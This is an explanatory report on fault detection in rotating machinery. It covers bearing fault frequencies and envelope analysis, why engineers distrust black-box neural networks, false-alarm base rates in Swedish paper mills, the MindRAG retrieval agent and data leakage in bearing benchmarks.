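# Why domain experts distrust black-box fault-detection models in industrial condition monitoring, and what interpretable alternatives offer

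## How machine faults are monitored and what a black-box model hides

Condition monitoring means measuring a machine's vibration, temperature, pressure and other properties while it runs, to detect a developing fault before the machine breaks down. Paper mills, power stations and helicopter fleets use it to repair parts when they need repair, instead of replacing them on fixed dates or waiting for them to fail. Much of the work concerns rotating machinery, where vibration gives early warning of a fault. For decades, engineers have interpreted that vibration with methods based directly on mechanics.

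Researchers now propose neural networks for the same job. These programs learn to tell healthy machines from faulty ones by adjusting a large set of numbers until they sort a collection of examples correctly. Many score very well in tests, yet plants have been slow to adopt them. One reason, though probably not the only one, is that the domain experts who have to act on a warning cannot see what it is based on. These experts are vibration analysts, maintenance engineers and others who know the machine and its faults but may know nothing about machine learning. They need both fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, and fault diagnosis, which establishes what is wrong and where.

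### One warning, from sensor to repair

A rolling bearing holds a turning shaft in place. It has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that usually stays still in its housing, balls or rollers between the rings, and a cage that spaces them evenly. *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues, 2021) describes the history of one such bearing, in a paper-drying cylinder at a Swedish mill.

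An accelerometer on the machine records the bearing's vibration and sends the recordings to a database, either on a schedule or when a reading looks abnormal. Monitoring software computes a few quantities from each recording, such as the overall vibration level or the strength of the vibration at frequencies associated with bearing damage. It raises an alarm when a value crosses the limit that analysts have set for that component. An analyst then opens the recording and decides whether the fault is real. If it is, the analyst writes a note in the database and, once the damage warrants it, a work order for the maintenance crew to repair or replace the part.

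Four months after the first sign of a fault in the dryer bearing, the analysts noted a low level of the signal that marks outer-ring damage and left the bearing in. By the tenth month the signal had grown and multiples of its frequency had appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz (Hz, or vibrations per second), and the analysts wrote the work order. Two months later the crew had replaced the bearing and the signal had gone.

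The software did only a small part of this work. According to Löwenmark and colleagues, industry has automated fault detection and partly automated identifying the type of fault. People still have to judge how severe the fault is, how long the part will last and what caused the damage. The decision with the most money at stake, to keep running for months on a bearing with a known fault, depended on that kind of judgement. Analysts also have to dismiss false alarms, which make up most of the alarms they receive.

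### Why a damaged bearing has its own frequency

Suppose a small crack opens in the outer ring. Each time a ball rolls over it there is a short impact, and the metal around it rings briefly, like a tapped bell. At constant shaft speed the balls arrive at regular intervals, so the impacts do too. Engineers call their rate the ball pass frequency of the outer race, or BPFO (the race is the track the balls run in). Matania, Bachar and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Processing for the Condition-Based Maintenance of Rotating Machines via Vibration Analysis*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different letters is:

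BPFO = (n/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

Here, n is the number of balls and f is the shaft speed in revolutions per second. The ball diameter is d, and the pitch diameter D is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. The contact angle φ is the tilt of the line along which each ball presses on the two rings. It is zero when the load acts straight across the shaft.

The formula follows from geometry. A ball that rolls without slipping between a still surface and a moving one travels at half the moving surface's speed, as a log does under a plank. When φ is zero, the inner track's diameter is D − d, so its surface moves at πf(D − d) and the ball centres move at half that speed. Each ball travels πD per lap, so it completes (f/2)(1 − d/D) laps per second, and n balls strike the crack n(f/2)(1 − d/D) times per second.

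A common test case comes from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, whose engineers cut small faults into motor bearings with electrical discharges and recorded the vibration from the motor housing, as Case Western Reserve University's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes. The bearing at the drive end has 9 balls, with d = 7.94 mm, D = 39.04 mm and φ = 0. At 1,797 revolutions per minute, f is 1,797/60 = 29.95 per second, and so:

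BPFO = 4.5 × 29.95 × (1 − 7.94/39.04) ≈ 107.4 Hz

That is one impact every 9.3 milliseconds. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus and the result is about 162 Hz, so the frequency shows which ring is damaged. The formula needs no training data, only the bearing's dimensions, which are in the maker's catalogue (NSK's *6205 Series* lists nine balls of 7.938 mm for a bearing of this size), and the speed, which the plant's operators know. The predicted frequency also matches measurements well. For one Case Western recording of an outer-ring fault, *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) reports a dominant component at 107.65 Hz, within 0.3% of the calculated value.

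Analysts often can't find a peak at 107 Hz in an ordinary spectrum, which plots how strongly a machine vibrates at each frequency, because shafts and gears vibrate more strongly at low frequencies and mask the bearing. But each impact also sets off ringing at much higher frequencies, where there is less other vibration. Analysts therefore filter the signal to keep a high band in which the ringing dominates, then trace the outline of what remains. This outline, called the envelope, jumps at every impact and then decays. Its spectrum, the envelope spectrum, shows how often the bursts repeat. An outer-ring fault produces a peak at the BPFO and usually more at two, three and four times that frequency. A healthy bearing has no such peaks, as the dataset paper *HUST bearing* (2023) illustrates.

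*Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics of Local Faults in Rolling Element Bearings*, an application note by Konstantin-Hansen for the Danish instrument maker Brüel & Kjær, describes a ship whose gearbox and propeller shaft had become noisy. The ordinary spectrum was crowded with gear vibration. The envelope spectrum, taken from a band around 2,600 Hz, had clear peaks at 35.19 Hz and its multiples, each flanked by smaller peaks 2.95 Hz away. That spacing matched the shaft's speed of 2.95 turns per second, which indicated damage on the rotating inner ring, because the damaged spot passes through the loaded side of the bearing once per turn. Inspection after the bearing was replaced confirmed the diagnosis.

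Balls slip a little, so a real fault frequency can differ from the calculated one by up to 2%, which for the Case Western bearing means a range of about 105 to 109.5 Hz. Konstantin-Hansen also tested a worn-out bearing in a lathe and found a peak at 79.78 Hz. This was two and a half times the shaft speed and one of a series of half-multiples, which indicated a loose bearing with no sign of damage to either ring. A 2% rule would have reported a damaged outer ring, because such damage would have produced a peak at 80.81 Hz. Someone who can see the neighbouring peaks can catch that mistake. The height of a peak is less informative because it depends heavily on where the sensor sits, which is partly why assessing severity still requires judgement and watching the trend.

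### What the network's answer leaves out

Some real faults produce no clear peak in the envelope spectrum. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) shows an outer-ring fault that an expert could not find there, which is a fair argument for trying another method. The paper's neural networks use the raw vibration signal instead of the envelope. Each takes 16,000 consecutive readings, covering a quarter of a second, and classifies them as healthy or faulty.

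Such a network, monitoring the dryer bearing, might return "fault, 0.97". The score looks like a probability, but nobody knows how often a 0.97 is right unless someone has compared the network's past scores with what crews found in that plant's machines. The output also gives the analyst no cause and no frequency to compare with the catalogue. Even a network trained to output "outer ring" gives no evidence for that diagnosis.

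The analyst also can't correct the network directly. Suppose the monitoring software has the shaft speed as 1,797 revolutions per minute when the machine was turning at 1,500. With the formula, the analyst changes one number, the expected peak moves from 107.4 to 89.6 Hz, and the analyst can check the same plot again at the new frequency. The network has no input for shaft speed. If it makes errors on slow machines, the plant can overrule it each time or have it retrained on new examples, but the analyst can't just enter the known relationship between speed and the expected peak.

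A model of this kind is a black box to its user, who cannot follow how it turns sensor data into a result. Anyone with the model file can print every number inside the network, but those numbers do not correspond to anything on the machine. Although the model may still be right more often than the formula, the analyst loses a way to tell which individual results are correct.

How much opacity explains the slow adoption of these models is debatable. Decker and colleagues call it a major obstacle to deployment. Löwenmark and colleagues also warn that black boxes undermine confidence, but they put more weight on the fact that plants rarely have recordings with reliable fault labels to train on. These claims can both be true, but the problems need different remedies, because better explanations don't help a network that hasn't been trained on the plant's real faults.

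### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

There are two broad responses to opacity, which people often confuse. The first is to use an interpretable model, one whose workings a person can read. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of the field, ties interpretability to structure and parameters that have a clear meaning, such as rules or physical quantities. An example is the rule "if the share of energy at the BPFO and its multiples exceeds this limit, report an outer-ring fault". Even when this rule is wrong, it is clear why it fired. Much monitoring software already works this way, as a knowledge-based system, a program that diagnoses from facts and rules taken from experts. Most of the work in building one is knowledge elicitation, which means getting what experts know into a form a program can use.

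The other response keeps the black box and adds a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after training to account for the model's output. A common form is feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to that output. An explanation's most important quality is faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model actually computes. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects to the whole approach because such methods approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to its reasoning. That objection is too broad for methods that work directly on the network's calculations, but unfaithful explanations are a real danger. Suppose all the damaged bearings in a training set ran on one motor, and the network learned to recognise that motor's hum. An unfaithful explanation could still point to the peak at 107 Hz, and an analyst would find it convincing.

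*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that anyone who wants to correct a fault in a model has to know which kind of explanation they have, because a post-hoc rationalisation may have little to do with how the model made its decision. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) recommends post-hoc methods for domain experts, on the grounds that built-in ones mostly help machine-learning engineers. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the second uses "built-in" to mean devices embedded in a neural network, which are harder for a maintenance engineer to follow than a short list of rules about bearing frequencies.

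### A missed fault and a needless stop

A detector can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. Recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are real faults. In a hypothetical plant, 20 of 1,000 bearings are damaged, and the software raises 90 alarms, 18 of them real. Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and precision is 18 out of 90, or 20%. The share of correct verdicts would be useless as the only measure here, because a system that never raised an alarm would still classify 980 of the 1,000 bearings correctly. Lowering the alarm limit tends to raise recall and lower precision, and Matania and colleagues describe the choice of limit as a trade-off between false alarms and missed faults.

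A missed fault and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. A missed fault can end in an unplanned stop that holds up an entire production line, and in a helicopter it can kill people. A needless stop loses production and wastes a good part, and opening a healthy machine sometimes introduces a fault. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes maintenance policy as an attempt to keep failure risk, downtime and unnecessary interventions all low.

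A rough calculation shows when stopping a machine is cheaper than running on. Let p be the probability that the fault is real and will lead to a breakdown, M the extra cost of that breakdown over a planned repair, and S the cost of a needless stop. Running on costs pM on average and stopping costs (1 − p)S, so stopping is cheaper once p exceeds S/(S + M). If M is twenty times S, the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%, so stopping can be cheaper even when the warning is very probably false. But the calculation needs a meaningful probability, and an unchecked score of 0.97 does not provide one. It also leaves out the option the paper mill took, which was to wait and watch the peak grow, and engineers can do that only if they can see the peak.

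### Acceptance, reliance and accuracy

Asking whether engineers trust a new detector can mean asking about their acceptance of it, their reliance on it, or their accuracy when using it. Acceptance is willingness to have and use the system, which researchers usually measure by asking people. Reliance is following the system's advice in practice, and it is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accuracy is the share of final diagnoses that are correct when a person works with the system.

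*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily trust in explainable AI (XAI) is confused with reliance on it. The paper compares two experiments that were both presented as measuring trust. One counted how often people went along with the machine, and the other used a questionnaire. These measures can give different results. In an older study the paper cites, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect whether people rely on a machine. Even so, most studies measure trust only by asking people about it, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023).

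Analysts' reliance on a diagnostic tool can also fail to match its accuracy. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, measured this with large language models as the analysts. Seven models diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant, first alone and then with the verdict of a separate diagnostic program. The models failed to take the program's correction in 140 of the 295 cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and gave up a correct answer for the program's wrong one in only 15 of 99. Accuracy rose from 64.67% to 77.43% with the advice, but the program alone scored 83.33%. Too little reliance did more harm than too much, and an engineer who dismisses a good detector loses accuracy in the same way.

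## Paper machines in northern Sweden: most alarms carry no useful information

Engineers sometimes have good reason to dismiss a warning, because most of the warnings they already get are useless to them. For their 2025 paper, Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and at an international supplier of equipment and monitoring systems. They report that analysts consider under 20% of alarms informative. The paper gives neither the number of interviewees nor a count of alarms, so the figure may be a rough estimate. SKF, the bearing maker that took part in the research, describes a similar problem in its article *Condition Monitoring with AI at Your Elbow*. In the worst case, it says, analysts spend several hours a day sifting through false alarms and bad data before they can start diagnosing anything.

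According to Luleå University of Technology's *KnowIT-FAST Project (2019-2023)* (2023), a trained engineer can recognise most bearing faults in a paper machine several months before the part needs replacing, but the training takes years and the mills are short of trained engineers.

The analysts wanted four things:

- fewer false alarms, especially from faulty cables and sensors
- alarms that come with an accurate estimate of how severe the fault is
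- better support for decisions, including access to the plant's past cases
- explainable models with simple interfaces, which would also help staff build their skills

They thought better severity estimates would make the most difference. They also asked for explainability, but a model that was only easier to understand would not meet their other three requests.

The alarms the analysts were complaining about come from limits they set themselves for each component, not from neural networks. Analysts can dismiss a bad alarm faster when they can read the rule behind it, but readability alone clearly hasn't made the alarms trustworthy.

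### How a good detector gives mostly false alarms

According to Löwenmark and colleagues, existing systems have high recall and low precision. Precision can be low even when a detector makes few mistakes, because damaged parts are rare. In a hypothetical mill, software checks 10,000 readings, of which 50 (0.5%) come from damaged parts. With 95% recall, it raises about 48 true alarms. A 2% false-positive rate on the 9,950 healthy readings adds 199 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore about 19%.

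In general, if q is the share of readings that are faulty, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

precision = qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

Improving recall barely raises precision, which would be only 20% even if the detector caught all 50 faults. The false-positive rate and the rarity of faults affect precision far more, as these hypothetical cases show. Each case assumes 10,000 readings and 95% recall.

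| Faulty readings | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 48 | 199 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 48 | 100 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 48 | 10 | 83% |
| 50% | 2% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The first and last rows describe the same detector. Nearly all its alarms are right in a test where half the recordings come from damaged bearings, but four out of five are wrong in the mill. The formula applies to both thresholds and neural networks, so a plant can learn very little from a high score on a balanced test about how many false alarms it will get.

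A false-positive rate of 0.1% would solve most of the problem if a detector could achieve it without losing recall. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors at that rate on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that uses liquid sodium. On the simulator, classical detectors reached a perfect detection rate on six of seven disturbances, while neural ones reached 0.89 or better on only two. On data from the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly and the neural detectors did worst. The disturbances imitated deliberate attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about worn bearings, but it gives reason to doubt that replacing thresholds with a neural network would fix the mills' alarms.

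Many false alarms in the mills come from the monitoring equipment itself. A damaged cable or sensor distorts the signal, often intermittently. So does an operator who knocks a cable, or strongly magnetic material that passes near a sensor. One analyst blamed a raised reading on the sensor because the live measurement looked like an enormous ski slope. (Analysts use "ski slope" for a spectrum that is very high at the lowest frequencies and falls away steeply, a common result of sensor trouble.)

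Normal changes in production can also cause false alarms. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026), a study of a steel mill's cold-rolling line, warns that algorithms can mistake new products, rare products and equipment upgrades for failures.

The strict precision of the mills' systems could be somewhat higher than 20%, however, because an alarm can be true without being informative. An alarm about a bearing that the analyst is already watching is true but adds nothing, and an alarm caused by a broken cable reveals a real fault, though not in the machine.

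### What false alarms do to the response

Löwenmark and colleagues report that false alarms add to analysts' workload and leave less time for improving maintenance and finding the causes of faults. People who get many false alarms may also start to answer real ones late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This could explain distrust in the mills, but they did not measure the effect or compare how quickly or how often analysts respond at high and low precision.

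If each of the 247 alarms in the first row took 15 minutes to check, the analyst would spend about 62 hours on them, including 50 hours on false alarms. An analyst who skipped half of the alarms at random would find only about 24 of the 50 faults. Recall for the plant as a whole would then be less than 48%, even though the software's recall would still be 95%.

So it is reasonable to doubt each alarm but unwise to ignore them. Acting on alarms too readily is also a mistake. The steel-mill study describes false alarms that lead to production stoppages and large, unnecessary maintenance costs.

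### Why the mills' records make poor training data

A trained model might tell a broken cable from a broken bearing better than a fixed limit does, but it needs examples with known answers to learn the difference, and the mills have few. In *Labelling of Annotated Condition Monitoring Data Through Technical Language Processing* (2023), Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues counted 2,385 analysts' notes from two paper mills over five years. Only 319, from the last six months, still had their recordings in the database. There were 38,597 recordings from within ten days before or after those notes, about 121 per note, and it's often unclear which of them show the fault.

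Part of the difficulty is that analysts write notes about a machine part, such as a roller, while the database stores signals by measuring point. A point is one type of signal from one sensor, such as the envelope signal from the sensor at the roller's drive end, and a part usually has two to four points. If a roller has four points and the fault is visible in only one, the note "bearing fault" still applies to all four. A model that correctly called one point faulty and three healthy would therefore score 25%, and it could reach 100% only by calling the healthy signals faulty.

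Timing makes the labels even less reliable. Bearing faults do not grow steadily, and their signs can almost vanish for a while after an analyst has written the note. A note that a bearing "was replaced" implies that the bearing was damaged in recordings made before the repair and healthy in those made after it, but the note isn't always dated the day of the repair. Some notes also need careful interpretation. In one, the analyst recorded that an outer-ring fault in the drive-end bearing was visible at the opposite end of the roller, and that the drive-end sensor was broken and needed replacing. A keyword search would find a bearing fault and a sensor fault and could easily assign both to the wrong signals.

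Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, also note that hand-entered maintenance records often contain errors, which experts currently correct by hand. The Luleå group has released 21,090 pairs of signals and notes from one year at a mill with two 80-metre machines. But *Dataset with condition monitoring vibration data annotated with technical language* does not identify the sensor or machine part behind each measurement, so outside researchers cannot tell which signals a note actually describes.

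In 2023, Löwenmark and colleagues reduced the effect of the noise by pooling recordings. They grouped the notes by meaning and gave a classifier sets of 50 recordings drawn at random from one group, expecting at least some to show the fault. The classifier separated cable and sensor faults from bearing faults with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.6%, but did poorly without pooling. The score is less useful to a mill than it looks, because the researchers used the notes to decide which recordings belonged together. An analyst who faces an unknown fault can only pool recordings from that one machine. The training recordings also came from the same faults as the test recordings, and from the days just before them.

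### MindRAG: diagnosis from similar past cases

The 2025 system, MindRAG, finds old recordings that resemble the new one and gives the analysts' notes on them to a large language model, which avoids training a new model on these labels. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them.

The researchers built a searchable store from a 150-gigabyte backup of a paper machine's monitoring database. Each entry joins one measuring point, one note and the recordings made around the date of that note.

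1. It rescales the spectrum so that each frequency becomes a multiple of the shaft speed. For the laboratory bearing described earlier, an outer-ring fault then always appears at about 3.58 times the shaft speed, so peaks recorded at different speeds line up.
2. It compares the rescaled spectrum with those in the store by cosine similarity. This treats each spectrum as a long list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists. Two spectra of exactly the same shape score 1.
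3. It takes the five most similar recordings, with their notes, their places in the machine and the number of days between each recording and its note. The time gap matters: a recording from ten days before the note "roller replaced" probably contains a fault, and one from ten days after probably doesn't.
4. A language-model agent, a program that can call software tools and decide what to do next, reads this material for every point on the part. It then asks for later recordings or raises an alarm with a written diagnosis.

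The agent's instructions include some of the analysts' judgement. The agent should wait for repeated evidence before reporting a cable or sensor fault, since those do little harm, and react faster to signs of a serious breakdown. The designers also wrote in the instructions that a wrong prediction will make the human lose trust, which they expected of analysts but did not test.

The retrieval worked well in one example. An analyst had noted a clear but weak outer-ring fault on a roller. For a recording made 17 days later, the closest match came from a drying cylinder, eleven days before a work order to replace its bearing. But for a recording made one day earlier at the same point, in which the fault was less visible, the closest match came from a part whose note was about a sensor due for replacement. The researchers think these two signals matched because their background noise was similar.

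An analyst can check this kind of explanation by opening the old recording, comparing the two spectra and reading what a colleague concluded at the time. If the old case looks nothing like the new one, they can reject the diagnosis. Operators liking such explanations doesn't show that the cases are good matches. The language model's step from five notes to one diagnosis is harder to follow than the search. The model writes out its reasons, but these may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis.

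The search uses cosine similarity, which ignores overall strength, so it cannot distinguish a weak signal from a strong one with the same shape. This is a problem because analysts most want help with severity. The researchers' extracted data also lacked bearing dimensions, so the system could not calculate fault frequencies. Its information about bearings comes largely from notes written by people who could calculate them.

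### Predicting the note

The researchers first tested the search without a language model, using 120 notes and recordings made from 50 days before each note to 20 days after. They predicted two things by a weighted vote among the ten most similar recordings, with closer matches counting more. The first was which component the signal came from. With the database's 126 components merged into 12 types, the prediction was right 91% of the time, and 81% when the search excluded recordings from the same measuring point.

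The other question was which of five kinds of note the analyst had written: a replacement, a cable or sensor fault, a bearing fault, a breakdown or something else. The vote was right 82% of the time when the search could return recordings from the same machine part, but only 36% when the researchers excluded that part. The average accuracy across the five classes, which stops common classes from dominating, was 24%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

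Only the lower figure is relevant to a new fault. When the store includes recordings of the same part, the search can find one that already has the note it is supposed to predict. The drop also shows how strongly each part's own background vibration distinguishes its recordings. A network trained on such data could easily learn to recognise the part instead of the damage, and someone who saw only the 82% would not be able to tell.

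The language-model agent used the same search, with the source part excluded, and did much better. It received recordings day by day up to the date of the note and could raise an alarm at any time. If it hadn't raised one by the end, it had to give a diagnosis anyway. A second language model compared its answers with the notes and judged 92 correct or partly correct and 38 wrong, an accuracy of 71%.

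The supporting numbers do not quite add up. They cover 130 assessments, although the earlier tests used 120 notes. The paper divides them into 77 alarms the agent chose to raise and 63 forced answers, which makes 140 (53 forced answers would fit the total). It also reports 65% accuracy without the 20 partly correct answers, which is right only if they are excluded from the total too. If they stay in the total but don't count as correct, accuracy is 72 out of 130, or 55%.

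Some of the improvement from 36% probably comes from easier marking. The vote had to pick one class, while the agent could mention several faults and get partial credit. The grader also had instructions to treat inner-ring and outer-ring faults as interchangeable. In one case the agent put an outer-ring fault first and a possible sensor problem second, and the note recorded a sensor replacement. The grader marked this correct, though under its instructions such an answer is partly correct.

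An experienced analyst helped check the first ten cases and judged the agent more leniently than the grader had. In two of them, the note recorded a routine roller change, which nobody could have predicted from a fault in the signal. The grader marked the agent wrong for suggesting minor sensor trouble, but the analyst accepted its answer. Ten cases are very few, though, and cable and sensor faults are common. Answering "cable or sensor fault" every time would have matched four of the ten notes, while the agent fully matched five by the grader's marks.

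Excluding the source part from the search may still leave clues. In another of the ten cases, a gearbox had been replaced because of an oil leak, and the search returned recordings from elsewhere with notes about a gearbox replacement. Those notes may well have described the same job, recorded against a neighbouring part. The store also contained recordings made after the case. The researchers argue that this is harmless because the machine ran in much the same way throughout. That is plausible for general vibration patterns, but it doesn't address the problem of shared notes.

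### Would it reduce false alarms?

To test how often the agent raised needless alarms, the researchers gave it 20 cases with recordings from about the first two and a half weeks after a replacement, when the part should have been healthy. It stopped early in two. The researchers count one as a false alarm and the other as redundant, and compare the resulting 5% false-alarm rate favourably with those of existing systems.

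That comparison mixes two measures. The 5% is a share of healthy cases, while the figure of under 20% for existing systems is a share of alarms. Suppose the agent watched 1,000 parts for the same period and five were damaged. Even if it caught all five, a 5% rate would mean about 50 false alarms among the 995 healthy parts, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. That would be worse than what the analysts have now. One false alarm in 20 cases is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the test can't show whether the agent would be better or worse than existing systems.

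The agent's own alarms were right 75% of the time in the main test, but every case there led up to a note. Löwenmark and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems would probably also do better on data with so many faults. They left out all recordings without notes. Such recordings make up nearly the whole database, and the agent would have to handle them in daily use. They call their results preliminary and want analysts to test the system further before any mill relies on its alarms.

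### Uses that need no diagnosis

The researchers consider the search of old notes the most mature part of the system. When asked which parts in one drying section had recorded bearing faults but no work order, the agent listed six, with the date and wording of each note. An analyst can verify such an answer in minutes, and analysts gave favourable feedback.

Users can also add to the system's knowledge in plain language, which an analyst can't do with an ordinary neural network. In one trial, a user told the agent in one sentence that variation in a sensor's bias voltage can indicate a cable or sensor fault. The agent saved the advice and applied it at once, but it did not use the method for finding sensor faults already in its knowledge base, so the user had no assurance that it would keep using that method.

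No field trial of MindRAG seems to have appeared by late 2026, but a similar idea has been deployed in working plants elsewhere. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes an assistant that combines maintenance records with operating data. Fixed rules check the language model's conclusions against the evidence and suppress unsupported ones before they reach the engineer.

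## Laboratory bearing data: what near-perfect test scores leave unproved

The accuracy of the paper-mill search fell from 82% to 36% once it could no longer return recordings of the machine part under test. Laboratory studies of bearing faults have the same weakness, but it is easier to measure because researchers know which bearing produced each recording. Much of the evidence comes from the Case Western Reserve University dataset, the source of the earlier 107 Hz example.

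### Twenty bearings and one motor

The test rig is a 2-horsepower electric motor. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, the artificial faults were 0.007 to 0.040 inches across (about 0.2 to 1 mm), in an inner ring, an outer ring or a ball. Engineers installed each damaged bearing in the motor and recorded the vibration at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower. The motor slowed from 1,797 to 1,720 revolutions per minute as the load increased. That 4% change lowers the outer-ring fault frequency of the drive-end bearing only from 107.4 to 102.8 Hz, so changing the load is a fairly mild test for a network.

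Each recording lasts about ten seconds, usually at 12,000 readings per second, with one accelerometer at the motor's drive end and another at its fan end. Researchers commonly use three fault sizes: 0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches. Three sizes, three fault types and two ends make 18 damaged bearings, and the dataset has one pair of healthy ones. Every combination of fault type, size and position therefore comes from a single physical bearing, which was recorded at every load. A network that could tell these 20 bearings apart could label every recording correctly without being able to detect damage.

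### How test answers leak into training

Data leakage happens when a flaw in collecting or dividing the data lets a model use a pattern that predicts the test answers but won't help in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found it in 17 fields, where it affected 294 papers. With bearings it typically happens like this:

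1. A researcher takes a ten-second recording of a bearing with an outer-ring fault, which has 120,000 readings, and cuts it into 58 windows of 2,048 readings.
2. Every window gets the label "outer-ring fault".
3. The researcher shuffles the windows from all the recordings and sets a fifth of them aside for testing. About 46 of the 58 go into training and 12 into the test.
4. The network learns whatever the 46 windows have in common. That could be the impacts from the crack, but it could also be background noise or the way the bearing sat in its housing that day.
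5. The 12 test windows have the same pattern, so the network labels them correctly.

Many researchers avoid splitting a recording between training and testing by training on some loads and testing on another. But the same damaged bearing then appears in both sets, at different loads. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) calls this bearing-level leakage and argues that all recordings of a bearing should go into the same set.

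A simulation of 48 bearings, half of them damaged, showed how leakage can inflate a score. Each bearing had three measurements that depended on damage and one that identified the bearing. The damage measurements averaged 0 for healthy bearings and 1.5 for damaged ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best rule for an unfamiliar bearing is to average the three damage measurements, which reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.58, and report damage if the result is above 0.75. That threshold is 1.3 of these smaller standard deviations from both 0 and 1.5, so the rule is right 90.3% of the time, and no method can do better from the damage measurements alone.

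Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted measurements, scored above 90.3% when the test included bearings from the training set. A researcher relying on that test would have chosen logistic regression, but a small decision tree did better on new bearings whenever there were at least four bearings to train on.

The problem is still common. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%, and five reported 100%.

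### The same network on unfamiliar bearings

*Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, 2022) proposed splitting the Case Western data by fault size, so that no damaged bearing appears in both the training and test sets. This cut the accuracy of leading networks from 95% to 53%, according to *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024). That paper also cites *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023), in which a much simpler method, naive Bayes, fell from 85.8% to 69.5% when the test used different damaged bearings. Both studies still used the single pair of healthy bearings in training and testing, so even the lower scores may be too high.

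A stricter split also leaves fewer bearings to train on, which could lower the score by itself. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues trained a network once and changed only the test. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random recording with a particular fault than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The table shows the average AUROC across fault types for networks that used the raw vibration signal. It covers datasets from Case Western, Paderborn University in Germany and the University of Ottawa in Canada.

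| Dataset | Unfamiliar bearings | Training bearings in another condition | Later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 63.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |

The condition in the middle column is a new load for Case Western, a new combination of speed and load for Paderborn and more severe damage for Ottawa. The gap between unfamiliar and familiar bearings is smallest for Ottawa, probably because its researchers recorded each bearing both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing doesn't reveal whether it was damaged.

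The Case Western test was harsh because each network trained on only three recordings, one per fault type. The researchers left out healthy bearings because including them risked leakage, so the 63.2% measures how well a network with very little training tells fault types apart, not whether it can detect a fault. Yet three recordings were enough for the same networks to score the 100% in the next column, on a test that many papers would have accepted.

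The researchers also looked inside one of these networks. The internal features that most influenced its output had similar values for the same bearing at every load, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same inner-ring or outer-ring fault. This suggests that the network had learned to recognise individual bearings.

Networks do much better on unfamiliar bearings when they have trained on a larger number of bearings. On the Case Western data, Rosa and colleagues' network averaged an AUROC of 91.1% when trained on two-thirds of the damaged bearings, but 79.8% when trained on one-third. Training on two-thirds of the bearings with only half of each recording still gave 90.4%. A longer recording of a bearing already in the training set may therefore help less than a short recording of a new one.

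Vieira and colleagues also tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on measurements that included the strength of the envelope spectrum at the calculated bearing frequencies. With a fuller training set than the one used for the table, it scored 85.1% on unfamiliar Case Western bearings, while their best network scored 74.5%. The network scored higher on the Ottawa data (93.1% to 85.6%) and on the Paderborn data, so using engineering measurements does not guarantee a better result.

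Even a score of 85.1% would be poor in a plant. At the setting that caught 90% of faults, the random forest also raised false alarms on 27% to 42% of the recordings without the fault in question. At those rates, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct in the hypothetical mill where 0.5% of readings come from damaged parts.

### Recordings that standard methods could not diagnose

In a 2015 benchmark, Smith and Randall applied three established techniques based on the envelope spectrum to the Case Western recordings. According to Rosa and colleagues' summary, relatively few recordings had the classic signs of their fault, and many had signs of mechanical looseness. Some, such as the outer-ring recording with the clear peak at 107.65 Hz, are easy to diagnose. The 0.014-inch inner-ring and outer-ring faults at the drive end and most of the ball faults were difficult or impossible to diagnose.

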